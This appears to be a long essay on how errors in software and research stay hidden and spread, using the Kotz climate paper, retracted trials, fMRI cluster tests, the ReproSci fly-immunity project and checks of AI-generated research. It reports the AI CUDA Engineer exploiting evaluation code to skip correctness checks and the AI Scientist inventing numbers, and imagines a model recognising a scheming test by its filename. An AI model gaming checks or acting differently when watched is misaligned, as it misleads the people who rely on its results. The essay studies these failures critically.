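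It is unclear how much of the burst came from a better model. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and the research group Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. A security start-up reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is unclear and may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms.

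Whether the burst came from the model or the money matters little for measuring delay. Suppose a project normally fixes 100 bugs a year with an average age of two years. A new tool finds those 100 and another 50 that are ten years old. The average age of the bugs fixed that year rises to 4.7 years, even though bugs are now less likely to stay hidden. A project that didn't use the tool would look better on both the number of bugs and their age. Past delays are also a poor guide to future ones when search changes this quickly, so the four-year average from 2022 may already be out of date for software that people scan with current AI models.

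### From programs to papers

A program that crashes alerts people who weren't trying to test it, whereas a paper with an error in its analysis reads just as well as a correct one. The pneumonia classifier's code, for instance, gave no warning. Research code crashes too, but researchers usually fix crashes before they publish, so most of the errors that remain in papers are ones that don't cause a crash.

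There is some evidence that software defects stay hidden longer when their effects are less obvious. In Qu's follow-up, deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, lasted 2.4 years on average, while race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact timing of events, lasted 5.0 years. Qu suggests that people notice a deadlock because it eventually freezes the system, while a race condition may corrupt data without anyone noticing. But race conditions are also hard to trigger, which could explain the difference by itself. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found no significant difference in how long different types of security flaw lasted within the kernel.

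It is also easier to agree that a program was wrong than that a research finding was, because a developer can apply the repair and run the program again to see whether the crash is gone. This check isn't foolproof. Qu describes a 2024 fix in the network-filtering code that a security researcher got around a year later. But a failed replication is usually harder to interpret.

This suggests that errors in papers last longer than kernel bugs, and that people find a smaller share of them. The error in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma went unnoticed for thirteen years, which would put it among the slowest 4% of kernel bugs to be found. This is only one case, and a widely used theorem gets far more scrutiny than most papers.

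Counts of known errors in research have the same problems as counts of known software defects. An AI system released last year will have few known errors even if its papers are bad, so comparing it with an older system requires correcting for the time it takes to find errors. If someone builds a much better checker for papers, the fields that use it first will seem to have the most errors.

Research could also adopt the kernel's practice of linking each fix to the cause of the bug. A published correction could identify the faulty step, the date it entered the work and the AI system that produced it. Such records are most useful when they start early. The kernel's developers began tagging their fixes in 2013, so the tags cannot be used to measure how quickly they had fixed bugs from 2010.

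## How hidden errors spread before they are found

The harm from an error grows as other people build on the result, and they have no reason to stop until someone reports the error. In the earlier example of the pneumonia classifier, another researcher may cite the inflated accuracy of 94% as fact. A team may copy the code, along with its bad data split, into a study of tuberculosis. A statistician may pool the 94% with results from other classifiers in a meta-analysis, and a medical society may rely on the meta-analysis when it recommends such tools to hospitals. The paper and code may also enter the training data of a later AI model, which may repeat the mistake when a user asks it to build a classifier.

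### A model of the spread

Suppose that r new works a year rely on a wrong claim and that the error comes to light after T years. If r stays the same, the error affects rT works. With 20 new works a year and a delay of three years, that makes 60. A claim that becomes popular gains more users each year. If reliance starts at r works a year and grows continuously at rate g, the number is

r(e^(gT) − 1)/g

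When reliance doubles every year, g is about 0.69, and the same claim affects about 202 works in three years.

Early discovery helps more when reliance is growing. Finding the error after two years instead of three would spare the works that appear in the third year, which are 20 of the 60 in the first case and about 115 of the 202 in the second.

r is hard to measure. Citation counts inflate it by including many papers that don't depend on the results they cite, but they also miss works that rely on a claim indirectly. The model also gives every work equal weight, so a student's thesis counts as much as a central bank's forecast.

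A work can also rely on a false claim and still reach the right conclusion if its other evidence is strong enough. If p is the share of affected works whose conclusions would change without the claim, an error that affects 202 works changes 202 × p conclusions.

### A climate estimate that central banks used

On 17 April 2024, *Nature* published an estimate of what climate change will cost the world economy, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They compared past weather with economic growth in regions around the world and projected that climate change would make global income 19% lower by 2050 than it would otherwise have been, and 62% lower by 2100 if emissions stay high. These losses were about three times as large as earlier estimates. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, one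 of the journal's anonymous reviewers wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results", but later approved the paper.

The most influential error was in the data for Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at the wrong exchange rates, while those from 2000 on came from the national statistics agency. Where the two series met, the country's output seemed to fall by almost 90% in a single year. World Bank figures for the past 40 years show no decline greater than 0.2%. The false swings were so large that they dominated the estimated link between weather and growth.

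Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the problem by removing one country at a time and repeating the analysis. Only removing Uzbekistan made much difference. Their critique appeared on 6 August 2025, almost 16 months after the paper. A week later, Schötz (2025) argued in *Matters Arising* that the paper also understated its uncertainty. Regional economies often rise and fall together, so data from a hundred regions contain less information than a hundred independent observations would.

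By then the estimate had spread far beyond climate research. Retraction Watch (2025) reports 168 citations of the paper, but its use by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, probably mattered more than most of these. In November 2024, the NGFS built the paper's formula for climate damage into the scenarios it publishes for assessing financial risk. NGFS (2024) announced that the projected loss of global GDP by 2050 under current policies had risen from 5% to 15%.

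The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which assesses the British government's finances, then used these scenarios. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), published on 8 July 2025, projected that with warming of just under 3°C, climate damage would make British GDP 7.8% lower by the early 2070s. That was 3 percentage points worse than it had projected a year earlier. The projected addition to government debt rose by 23 percentage points, to 56% of GDP. Evans's article *OBR* (2025), on the climate website Carbon Brief, reported the new figures the same day and quoted a Reuters headline about them. Hsiang's team published its critique four weeks later.

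The number's origin became harder to see at each step. The OBR compared the NGFS estimate with those of other research teams and judged it in line with them. Its table lists the estimate under the NGFS's name, so readers could not tell from the table that it depended on Kotz and colleagues' paper.

Researchers still disagree about how much the conclusion changes without the error. When Hsiang's team left out Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% for 2050 and from 62% to 23% for 2100. Kotz and colleagues instead corrected the Uzbek data and changed their statistical model, and got a loss of 17% for mid-century. The likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Hsiang objects to changing the method after the original result has failed. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. *Nature* retracted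 the paper on 3 December 2025, with the authors' agreement, because the changes were too large for a correction.

All of these central estimates are losses, so the dispute matters less to someone who cited the paper only to say that climate change harms the economy. But the NGFS and the OBR needed a number, and 6% and 17% have very different consequences for a budget. It is unclear how much of the OBR's 3-point increase came from the error, because the new formula also included rainfall and temperature swings and allowed losses to persist for up to ten years. According to NGFS (2025), the paper did not affect the NGFS's short-term scenarios or most projections of the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy.

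### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

The Kotz case is a single paper with unusually prominent users. Researchers can study more cases in medicine, because systematic reviews list the trials whose data they pool, and a researcher can remove a bad trial and recalculate the result.

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,330 retracted randomised trials. The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, but a quarter of the trials took about seven and a half years or longer to be retracted. These times are only a rough guide to how long errors stay hidden, because someone may have reported a problem well before the journal acted, and only 71% of the retractions involved problems with the data.

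Google Scholar listed about 50,000 citations of these trials, but the team found only 847 systematic reviews that had pooled their data. These reviews included 312 of the trials, just under a quarter. Xu and colleagues write that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but this average leaves out the trials that reached none of the reviews the team counted. Of the 847 reviews, 523 appeared before journals had retracted any of the trials in them, so checking for retractions could not have prevented the problem in those reviews.

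The team then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The result changed direction in 8.4% of them, for example from favouring a drug to favouring its alternative. It gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. In almost four-fifths of the meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the significance changed. Retracted trials typically made up a sixth of the studies in a meta-analysis, so the other trials could outweigh them. Small meta-analyses had fewer trials to offset the retracted ones. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted.

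Smaller studies also find that most conclusions stay the same when unreliable studies are removed. GPnotebook summarises a 2025 analysis by Possamai and colleagues in which removing a retracted study changed the statistical significance of 18 out of 173 meta-analyses, about 10%. The blog post *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes Avenell and colleagues, who examined 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that cited unreliable trial reports from one research group. They judged that the findings of 13 would probably change without those reports and were unsure about another 8.

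For pooled medical evidence, then, p is between 0.1 and 0.2. If p is 0.2, the conclusions of about 40 of the 202 works in the model would change. p is probably higher for works that rely on a single source, as the NGFS scenarios did for climate damage.

Xu and colleagues took the 68 reviews whose conclusions had changed most and found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from them. Some of these documents were published before the retractions and some after, and a guideline may not depend on the result that changed. For example, a 2019 Canadian guideline advises against offering aromatase inhibitors alone to couples with unexplained infertility, because they have no benefit over the older drug clomiphene. One of the reviews behind it had found no clear difference in the number of mature follicles between clomiphene and letrozole, an aromatase inhibitor. When one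 retracted trial is excluded, letrozole produces slightly more. But the outcome that matters to couples is having a baby, so the recommendation may still be right.

In another case, a 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, citing the large amount of data and "valid meta-analyses". The guideline used a review that included a meta-analysis of eight trials on whether the drug droperidol causes dizziness. Journals have retracted all eight trials. Droperidol may still be safe, but those trials no longer provide any evidence of it.

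All these studies start from trials that journals have already retracted. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, calls such trials "the tip of a much larger iceberg" of flawed evidence. A bad trial stays in a meta-analysis at least until someone discovers that it is bad.

### A setting in brain-imaging software

An error in a research tool can spread by producing a new false result in each study that uses the tool. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across many thousands of small volumes of the brain. To find activity linked to a task, researchers often mark every volume whose signal passes a threshold, then test whether the marked volumes form larger clusters than chance would produce.

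In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues reported that several common software packages found clusters of brain activity far too often. They had analysed scans of resting people as if the people had been doing a task at certain times, so any activity the software linked to the task was a false positive. According to *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, the cluster test fails only when researchers set a low threshold for marking volumes as active. The formula for the size of chance clusters is an approximation that is inaccurate at low thresholds. Tests based on the height of the strongest signal worked acceptably.

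It is hard to say how long the error had been hidden, because the same article describes the failure as already well known, but researchers who accepted the software's settings may never have heard of it. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that users of one package, FSL, mostly kept its default threshold of p = 0.01, although several papers had strongly recommended the stricter 0.001.

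Of the 388 fMRI studies in the survey, 270 used cluster tests, and 142 of these either chose a threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one. The problem could have affected those 142 studies, which are 37% of the total. The corresponding share was about 46% in an earlier survey cited in this one.

The number of wrong conclusions could be far smaller than that, because a study that used the loose threshold may have found an effect strong enough to pass the strict one too. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, point out that results also depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample their scans, which Eklund's team had left at the default. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, responded to critics by testing further experimental designs. Someone would have to reanalyse a study's data to learn whether its finding survives,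 and 21 of the surveyed studies did not report the threshold they had used.

For a faulty software setting, the spread model has to be applied twice, first to the studies that used the setting and then to the works that rely on those studies. If 60 studies used the setting and five later works rely on each, up to 300 works depend on it indirectly. Most of their authors may never have used the software.

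### Errors that AI systems pass on

AI can shorten the time between one piece of research and the next from months to hours. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a system called FARS that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. If they had all relied on one faulty dataset, the error would have affected 100 papers in under ten days. That rate equals more than 3,800 works a year in the spread model, so a delay that does modest harm in human research could do far more in AI-generated research. The same survey warns that early errors can grow in later stages of a project when AI systems produce plausible outputs without keeping the evidence behind them.

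Some AI errors can also gain credibility as they are copied. Language models sometimes invent references to papers that don't exist, and the fabricated citations in NeurIPS 2025 papers got past expert reviewers. A second author, or an AI agent writing a literature review, may copy such a reference from a published paper without looking it up. The invented paper then has two citations and looks more credible to the next reader.

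Whether a reference to an invented paper dies out depends on how often people and agents copy it. If every two papers containing it lead to one more on average, a single original results in about two papers in total, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each paper leads to two more, there are 31 after four rounds of copying. Correcting the first paper doesn't correct the other 30, and the invented paper has no author who could retract it.

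A reference to a nonexistent paper mainly wastes the time of readers who look for it if the claim it supports is true and well supported elsewhere. But if nobody has ever tested the claim, the reference makes that harder to notice, and checking the claim seems less necessary as citations accumulate.

No one knows how often invented references spread this way. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes how papers and citations can re-enter research through search tools, AI agents and training data, but finds much less direct evidence for these long-term effects than for the growth in AI-written papers. It points out that reuse of a paper doesn't prove that its errors affected a later system, which would require tracing the effect back to that paper. This is especially hard for training data, because a model can repeat a false claim without citing its source.

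Metrics are scores that researchers use to compare methods, and a flawed one can do more damage than a false claim. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to move from improving scores on human-chosen metrics to inventing their own. They imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it may recognise the test and behave well for that reason.

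Suppose a second agent then tries 20 training methods and keeps the two with the highest scores. Eighteen of the methods make models slightly more honest, while the other two only make them better at recognising tests. If recognising the test raises the score more than a little extra honesty does, the agent will keep the two useless methods. The share of methods that exploit the flaw rises from 10% of those tried to 100% of those kept. An agent that optimises a flawed metric favours the methods whose scores are most inflated, so it can amplify an error that a citation would only repeat.

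Other agents may then use the two methods in their own projects and confirm with the same test that they work. Ten such papers would look like ten separate pieces of evidence, even though one leaked file name could explain all their results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety assessments may become overconfident if they combine studies that share methods as if they were independent.

This case is hypothetical, and the damage would depend on what the agents had saved. If they kept all 20 methods, a researcher who noticed the file name could rename the file and rerun the comparison. Otherwise, she would also have to recreate the 18 better methods that the second agent had rejected.

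## What it means when no error has been found

People keep relying on a wrong result partly because nobody has reported a problem with it. How much the lack of reports should reassure them depends on d, the chance that an error would have been found by now. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, gives the example of fossils. Few animals leave any, so a gap in the fossil record is only weak evidence that a species never existed. Similarly, the lack of reported errors in a paper is only weak evidence that it is correct if hardly anyone has checked it.

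### How much silence should change the odds

Let e be the chance that a paper is wrong before anyone looks at its record. A wrong paper still has no reported error with probability 1 − d. If there are no false alarms, a correct paper never has a reported error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a paper with no reported error is wrong:

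P(wrong | silence) = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)]

Suppose an AI system has written 1,000 papers and 300 of them are wrong, so e = 0.3. If d = 0.08, as in the earlier example after three years, 24 of the errors have been reported. Of the 976 papers with no reported error, 276 are wrong, or 28%. Three years without a reported error have therefore lowered the chance that a paper is wrong by less than two percentage points. If d = 0.9, 270 errors have been reported, and only 30 of the other 730 papers are wrong, or 4%.

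Waiting longer helps little in the first case, because even when d reaches its maximum of 0.16, a paper with no reported error still has a 26% chance of being wrong.

The 28% is an average over two very different groups, papers that have passed a test and papers that nobody has tested. In the earlier example, people have tested a tenth of the wrong papers after three years. If they test correct papers at the same rate, they have tested 100 of the 1,000 papers by then. Of these, 76 passed, and 6 of the 76 are wrong (8%). Of the 900 untested papers, 270 are wrong, the same 30% as at the start. Passing a test is therefore much stronger evidence that a paper is correct than the absence of a reported error. But readers can tell the two groups apart only if testers publish the tests that papers pass as well as the ones they fail.

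False alarms change the formula slightly. Let f be the chance that someone has by now wrongly reported an error in a correct paper. Then

P(wrong | silence) = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

A false alarm removes a correct paper from the group with clean records, so wrong papers make up a larger share of those that remain. The effect is usually small. If tests wrongly reject 5% of correct papers, f is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 in the first case, and the chance of error is still 28%. With d = 0.9, raising f from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance of error from 4.1% to 4.5%. But if critics attack correct papers as often as wrong ones, f equals d, and a clean record is no evidence that a paper is correct.

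### Overestimating the chance of detection

Nobody knows d exactly, and a reader who overestimates it will be too confident that a paper is correct when no error has been found. Search teams have the same problem when they look for a wreck and don't find it. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that should have sent out sound signals under water. Two ships listened for 31 days, mostly along the planned route, and heard nothing.

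A year later, French investigators asked a team of search analysts to map where the wreck probably lay. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they accounted for the failed searches. They multiplied each location's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. This is the same calculation as the formula for papers.

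They gave the ships' sensors a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range, and each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. After allowing for the chance that the same impact destroyed both beacons, they put the overall chance of detection at 77%. They therefore cut the probability of each location the ships had covered to 23% of its previous value, before rescaling. But the wreck lay in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it made no sound. If both beacons were dead, as seems likely, the true chance of detection was zero, and the lack of a signal was no evidence about where the plane was.

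Stone and colleagues had doubts about the beacons and drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas. They concluded that they should have estimated the location of the wreck and the state of the beacons together. According to the *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), this would also have given the probability that the beacons had failed.

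The absence of reported errors is evidence about the checkers as well as the papers. Suppose a developer knows from its own audits that 30% of its system's papers are wrong. It thinks outsiders are equally likely to check the papers carefully (d = 0.9) or not check them at all (d = 0). Nobody then reports an error in the next ten papers. Careful checkers would report no errors in ten papers only about 4% of the time (0.73^10), so the developer should now be 96% sure that nobody is checking. Each paper's chance of being wrong has fallen only from 30% to 29%. Without the audits, the developer could not tell whether the papers were sound or nobody had checked them.

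### What happened to 1,006 claims about fruit flies

To estimate d for a real field, someone has to test the old claims that no one else has tested. Bruno Lemaitre, an immunologist at EPFL in Switzerland, did this for his own field, the immune system of the fruit fly *Drosophila*. The project, ReproSci, took more than six years. In *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, Lemaitre and colleagues (2026) analyse 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011. Even the newest papers had been out for about 14 years.

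Hannah Westlake, a researcher in Lemaitre's laboratory, read each paper, listed its claims and compared them with the rest of the literature. Lemaitre reviewed her work. They called a claim verified if later studies had confirmed it, challenged if later studies had contradicted it, and unchallenged if no later study had addressed it. Two smaller categories, partially verified and mixed, contain claims with incomplete or conflicting later evidence. They wanted to know whether each conclusion was true, so a claim could count as verified even if the original experiment was faulty.

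Nine laboratories then ran new experiments on 45 of the unchallenged claims.

| Status | Claims, from published work alone | Claims, after the new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 603 (60%) | 610 (61%) |
| Partially verified or mixed | 87 (9%) | 87 (9%) |
| Challenged | 31 (3%) | 69 (7%) |
| Unchallenged | 285 (28%) | 240 (24%) |

Thirty-eight of the 45 claims failed. These failures more than doubled the number of challenged claims in the field, although the experiments covered less than a sixth of the claims that nobody had followed up.

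The team picked 31 of the 45 because they looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. Some had been disputed at conferences, and others had appeared in leading journals without any follow-up. Lemaitre's laboratory had already tried some of them without success, so their failure is less surprising. The team picked the other 14 because they were easy to test, and 7 of those failed too.

The experiments often used different methods from the original papers, which can expose errors that an exact repeat would miss. One paper had reported that the gene *wntD* holds back part of the fly's immune response. Westlake and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity*, got the same result with the original mutant flies, but not with flies that had a different mutation in the same gene. Some other genetic peculiarity of the original flies had probably caused the effect,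 which would make the paper's claim wrong.

### How many untested claims might be wrong

After the experiments, 240 of the 1,006 claims remained untested. The total number of wrong claims is between 69 (7%), if all 240 are correct, and 309 (31%), if all 240 are wrong. Half of the easy-to-test claims failed, and if half of the 240 are also wrong, the total is 189 (19%). Published work had challenged only 31 claims (3%).

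The 19% is an illustration, not an estimate, because 14 claims is a very small sample. Even if the team had drawn them at random, 7 failures out of 14 would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%, which would put the total between 13% and 25%.

The team also didn't choose these claims at random, and it is hard to say which way this skews the result. If a claim is easy to test and nobody has published a test of it, perhaps several people tried to reproduce it, failed and didn't publish, in which case easily tested claims would be wrong more often than the rest. But claims that are hard to test may come from more complicated experiments, in which more can go wrong. Applying the overall failure rate of 84% to the 240 would certainly be a mistake, since the team chose most of the 45 claims because they looked wrong.

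Lemaitre's team assessed the 240 claims individually and judged 111 consistent with current knowledge and 22 inconsistent. It could not classify the other 107. Counting the 22 and half of the 107 as wrong gives a total of about 14%. EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases* puts the figure at 15% to 18%. Both estimates are several times the 3% that a reader of the literature would have found.

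If 189 claims are wrong, published work had exposed 31 of them before the new experiments, so d was about 0.16. Of the 975 claims with no published challenge, 158 (16%) would be wrong, which is only slightly below the 19% error rate for all claims.

The 975 include 690 claims with at least some published support, which the illustration treats as correct. The other 285 had no follow-up. All 158 hidden errors are among these 285 claims, so 55% of the claims without a follow-up would be wrong, nearly three times the rate for all claims. Their error rate is higher than the overall rate whatever the guess about the 240. Even if all of those are correct, 38 of the 285 were wrong (13%), compared with 7% overall.

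In this field, a complete lack of follow-up was a bad sign. This is probably because researchers publish when a claim helps them discover something new, and drop the subject when they can't get the claim to work. So correct claims gradually leave the unchallenged group, while many wrong ones stay.

### What the reviewers questioned

The journal *eLife* publishes reviewers' reports alongside papers, and the reports on ReproSci raise several doubts about these numbers.

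One reviewer of Lemaitre and colleagues pointed to the gap between the 61% of claims that the project counts as verified and the 16% that passed the new experiments. The team chose suspicious claims for those experiments, which explains much of the gap. But researchers who retest a claim may also tend to get the result they expect, or find it easier to publish a confirmation than a refutation. If so, some verified claims are also wrong, and the illustrative 19% is too low. Only new tests of a random sample of claims, including verified ones, could settle this. Another reviewer described the project as an expert assessment of the literature, because it depends on published papers, which may be biased or fraudulent. Lemaitre replied that the team did not take papers at face value, and gave the example of a claim it classed as challenged although the original article had more than 600 citations.

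A reviewer of Westlake and colleagues' paper worried about the opposite mistake. Many of the new experiments used few flies, had few repeats and lacked a statistical analysis, which the reviewer called "slippery ground for declaring a published study to be untrue". A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so some of the 38 failures may be false alarms. At least one experiment may have tested the wrong thing. A 2001 paper had claimed, according to another reviewer, that a certain receptor helps fly cells bind to bacteria, but the new experiment tested whether the receptor helps the cells engulf them.

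The reviewers also criticised the project for treating unchallenged claims the same as verified ones. When the team looked for characteristics that predict errors, it compared challenged claims with all the others, which makes neglected research look reliable. About 29% of claims in lower-impact journals were unchallenged, compared with 18% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, so errors in the lower-impact journals were less likely to be found.

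The team then repeated the analysis without the unchallenged claims. The odds of being challenged were still 3.3 times as high for claims from the world's top 50 universities as for claims from unranked institutions, down from 3.7. But when the team counted only challenges that others had published before ReproSci's experiments, the ratio fell to 1.4, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 3.9. Either there were too few published challenges to show the pattern, or the pattern came partly from the team's choice of which claims to test.

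Finally, two people made all the classifications, and there are no data on how often others would have agreed with them. Lemaitre was also a co-author of 44 of the 400 papers. In reply, the team pointed out that its judgements had been public for months and that feedback from other researchers had changed the status of only three claims. But this too is an argument from silence, and the team wrote that it had expected more feedback. If few colleagues read the entries closely, the small number of corrections is weak evidence that the entries are accurate.

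### When silence is good evidence

People often reason from silence, and they are often right to. Someone who has heard nothing about the main bridge in her town collapsing can be sure that it is still standing. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of when such reasoning is reliable. A source must reliably cover the subject, have had enough time to report the news, and have reported nothing. The person must also be someone who would have received the report. The bridge example easily meets these conditions, but most research papers have no source that reliably covers them.

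Coverage improves as more people use a result, provided they would notice an error independently. If 100 groups use a wrong result and each has a 2% chance of discovering and reporting the error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If all 100 share the same blind spot, the chance stays close to 2%. With e = 0.3, silence would lower the chance of error to 5% in the first case and leave it at almost 30% in the second.

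Early studies in flies reported that LPS, a molecule from the surface of some bacteria, activates one of the fly's main defences. But the commercial LPS that laboratories used also contained another bacterial molecule, peptidoglycan, and the flies were reacting to that. Repeating the experiments with the same product would have kept confirming the mistake, no matter how many laboratories did so. Researchers discovered the error when they used highly purified molecules.

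Users will also notice an error only if it has a visible effect on their work. Flies that lack a working Toll pathway, another of their main defences, are very vulnerable to fungi. A laboratory that infects such flies will soon notice if they survive as well as normal ones. Lemaitre and colleagues say that laboratories routinely verify many of the field's old claims in this way, without setting out to test them. A claim that a protein has some minor additional function may never affect anyone else's experiment, so an error in it can go unnoticed for decades.

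Even people who notice an error may not report it. *Fly immunity*, ReproSci's public database, explains that researchers often contradict wrong claims discreetly, discuss them informally or simply ignore them. Experts usually know which claims to avoid, while newcomers may waste time building on them. Lemaitre told EPFL that such claims are most effectively "corrected" when people forget them, typically after 10 or 15 years. An outsider who finds no criticism of an old paper therefore can't tell whether specialists trust it or gave up on it long ago. Asking a few of them could be more informative than searching the literature again. People are more likely to report errors when they benefit from doing so, as when a company offers rewards for security flaws or a rival can publish a refutation in a good journal.

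Where these conditions hold, a result that has lasted deserves confidence, and much of fly immunology seems to meet them. By the time of the project, later papers had followed up 721 of the 1,006 claims, fully confirming 84% of these and contradicting 4%. Publication bias may have inflated the 84%, but it would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. More than 90% of the confirmations came from independent laboratories. Lemaitre's team concludes that a little over 80% of all the claims are sound, which suggests that most of what fly immunologists rely on is true.

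The formula supports this too. If a result starts with a 30% chance of being wrong and each test would expose an error 80% of the time, passing one test lowers the chance to 8%, and passing a second, independent test lowers it to less than 2%. Heavy use can amount to dozens of such tests, but only if it reaches the faulty part. The Linux network-filtering bug survived 19 years of heavy use because it appeared only in one rare situation.

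## What later checks have found in AI-generated research

AI-generated research is too new for a study like Lemaitre's, which re-examined claims published at least 14 years earlier. The evidence so far comes from individual claims that outsiders examined soon after release and from studies in which experts checked a set of AI outputs. The individual claims show who finds errors and how, while the studies give some idea of how many errors there are.

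### Papers that nobody else would have checked

In autumn 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers for about 15 dollars each. By February 2025 more than 100 works had cited Sakana's description of it, but Beel, Kan and Baumgart knew of no comprehensive independent test. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), they installed the system and had it look for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products.

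The AI Scientist worked on twelve ideas, two of which the researchers had supplied. Five experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven each led to a manuscript, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to try four settings of an energy-saving method for evaluating models, but the code used the same setting every time and never reran the standard method for comparison. The energy-saving method appeared to perform better than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because by design it can only save energy. Another manuscript presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of an energy-efficient algorithm, although memory use had gone up.

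The team found these faults quickly because it had the code and had written the program that the AI Scientist modified. The system's built-in reviewer, which is given only the text of a paper, recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed the serious faults. Its rejections were not very informative, because it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

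Four out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 90%, and the system ran on a language model from May 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Waiting for other researchers to find the errors could still have missed them. Suppose a journal had published the four faulty manuscripts, and other researchers had tested them about as often as ordinary psychology or biomedical papers, with a coverage of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 0.8. Each error would have had a 2.4% chance of ever being found, and the chance that none would ever be found is 0.976^4, or 91%.

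### A speed-up that outsiders could time

Another Sakana system got much more scrutiny. In February 2025 the company presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The hardware site Hackster reported the claimed gains over ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

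Outsiders tried to confirm the speed-ups and could not. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. By 24 February, Sakana had admitted that this flaw let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick in which the kernel does nothing, but the test program reads its output from memory that may still hold the correct answer from an earlier calculation. If it does, the kernel passes the test and appears extremely fast.

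This error surfaced in less than a month because the claimed speedup was very large and easy to check. Anyone with the code and a suitable chip could time a kernel, and many programmers would have liked one that ran 100 times faster. If the same flaw had made a kernel look 8% faster in the appendix of an obscure paper, probably nobody would have checked.

### Proofs that experts were waiting for

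The First Proof project arranged for experts to check AI-generated mathematics. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that they had already answered in their own research, and they withheld the answers until 13 February 2026.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. OpenAI initially believed its proof for the second question was likely correct. Six days later, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said the proof now seemed incorrect, based on the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The company thought at least five of the other proofs had a high chance of being correct, and several were still under review.

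The organisers had also tried the questions on AI models. Scientific American reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but that only two were correct and a nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

Ordinary proofs rarely get this much scrutiny. Most of the ten questions came from lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger works, which one referee might glance at in a normal submission. Here, mathematicians around the world were watching, and someone already knew an answer to each question and had promised to publish it.

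For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and that two or three referees graded each one without knowing which system had written it. If all 30 referees worked through the two-day grading meeting, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One of these solutions took a new approach that impressed the referees.

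The faulty solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some cited "standard arguments" for a key claim, and others cited papers that did not contain the result. A referee who checked a few steps at random would therefore mostly have picked sound ones.

A third round followed in October. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the best of five systems produced passing solutions to nine of ten problems, and the worst produced none. The problems and scoring differed from those of the second round, so comparing the two rounds can't show how fast AI is improving. But the third-round results do show that error rates for AI-generated proofs vary widely between systems.

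### Correct proofs of problems already solved

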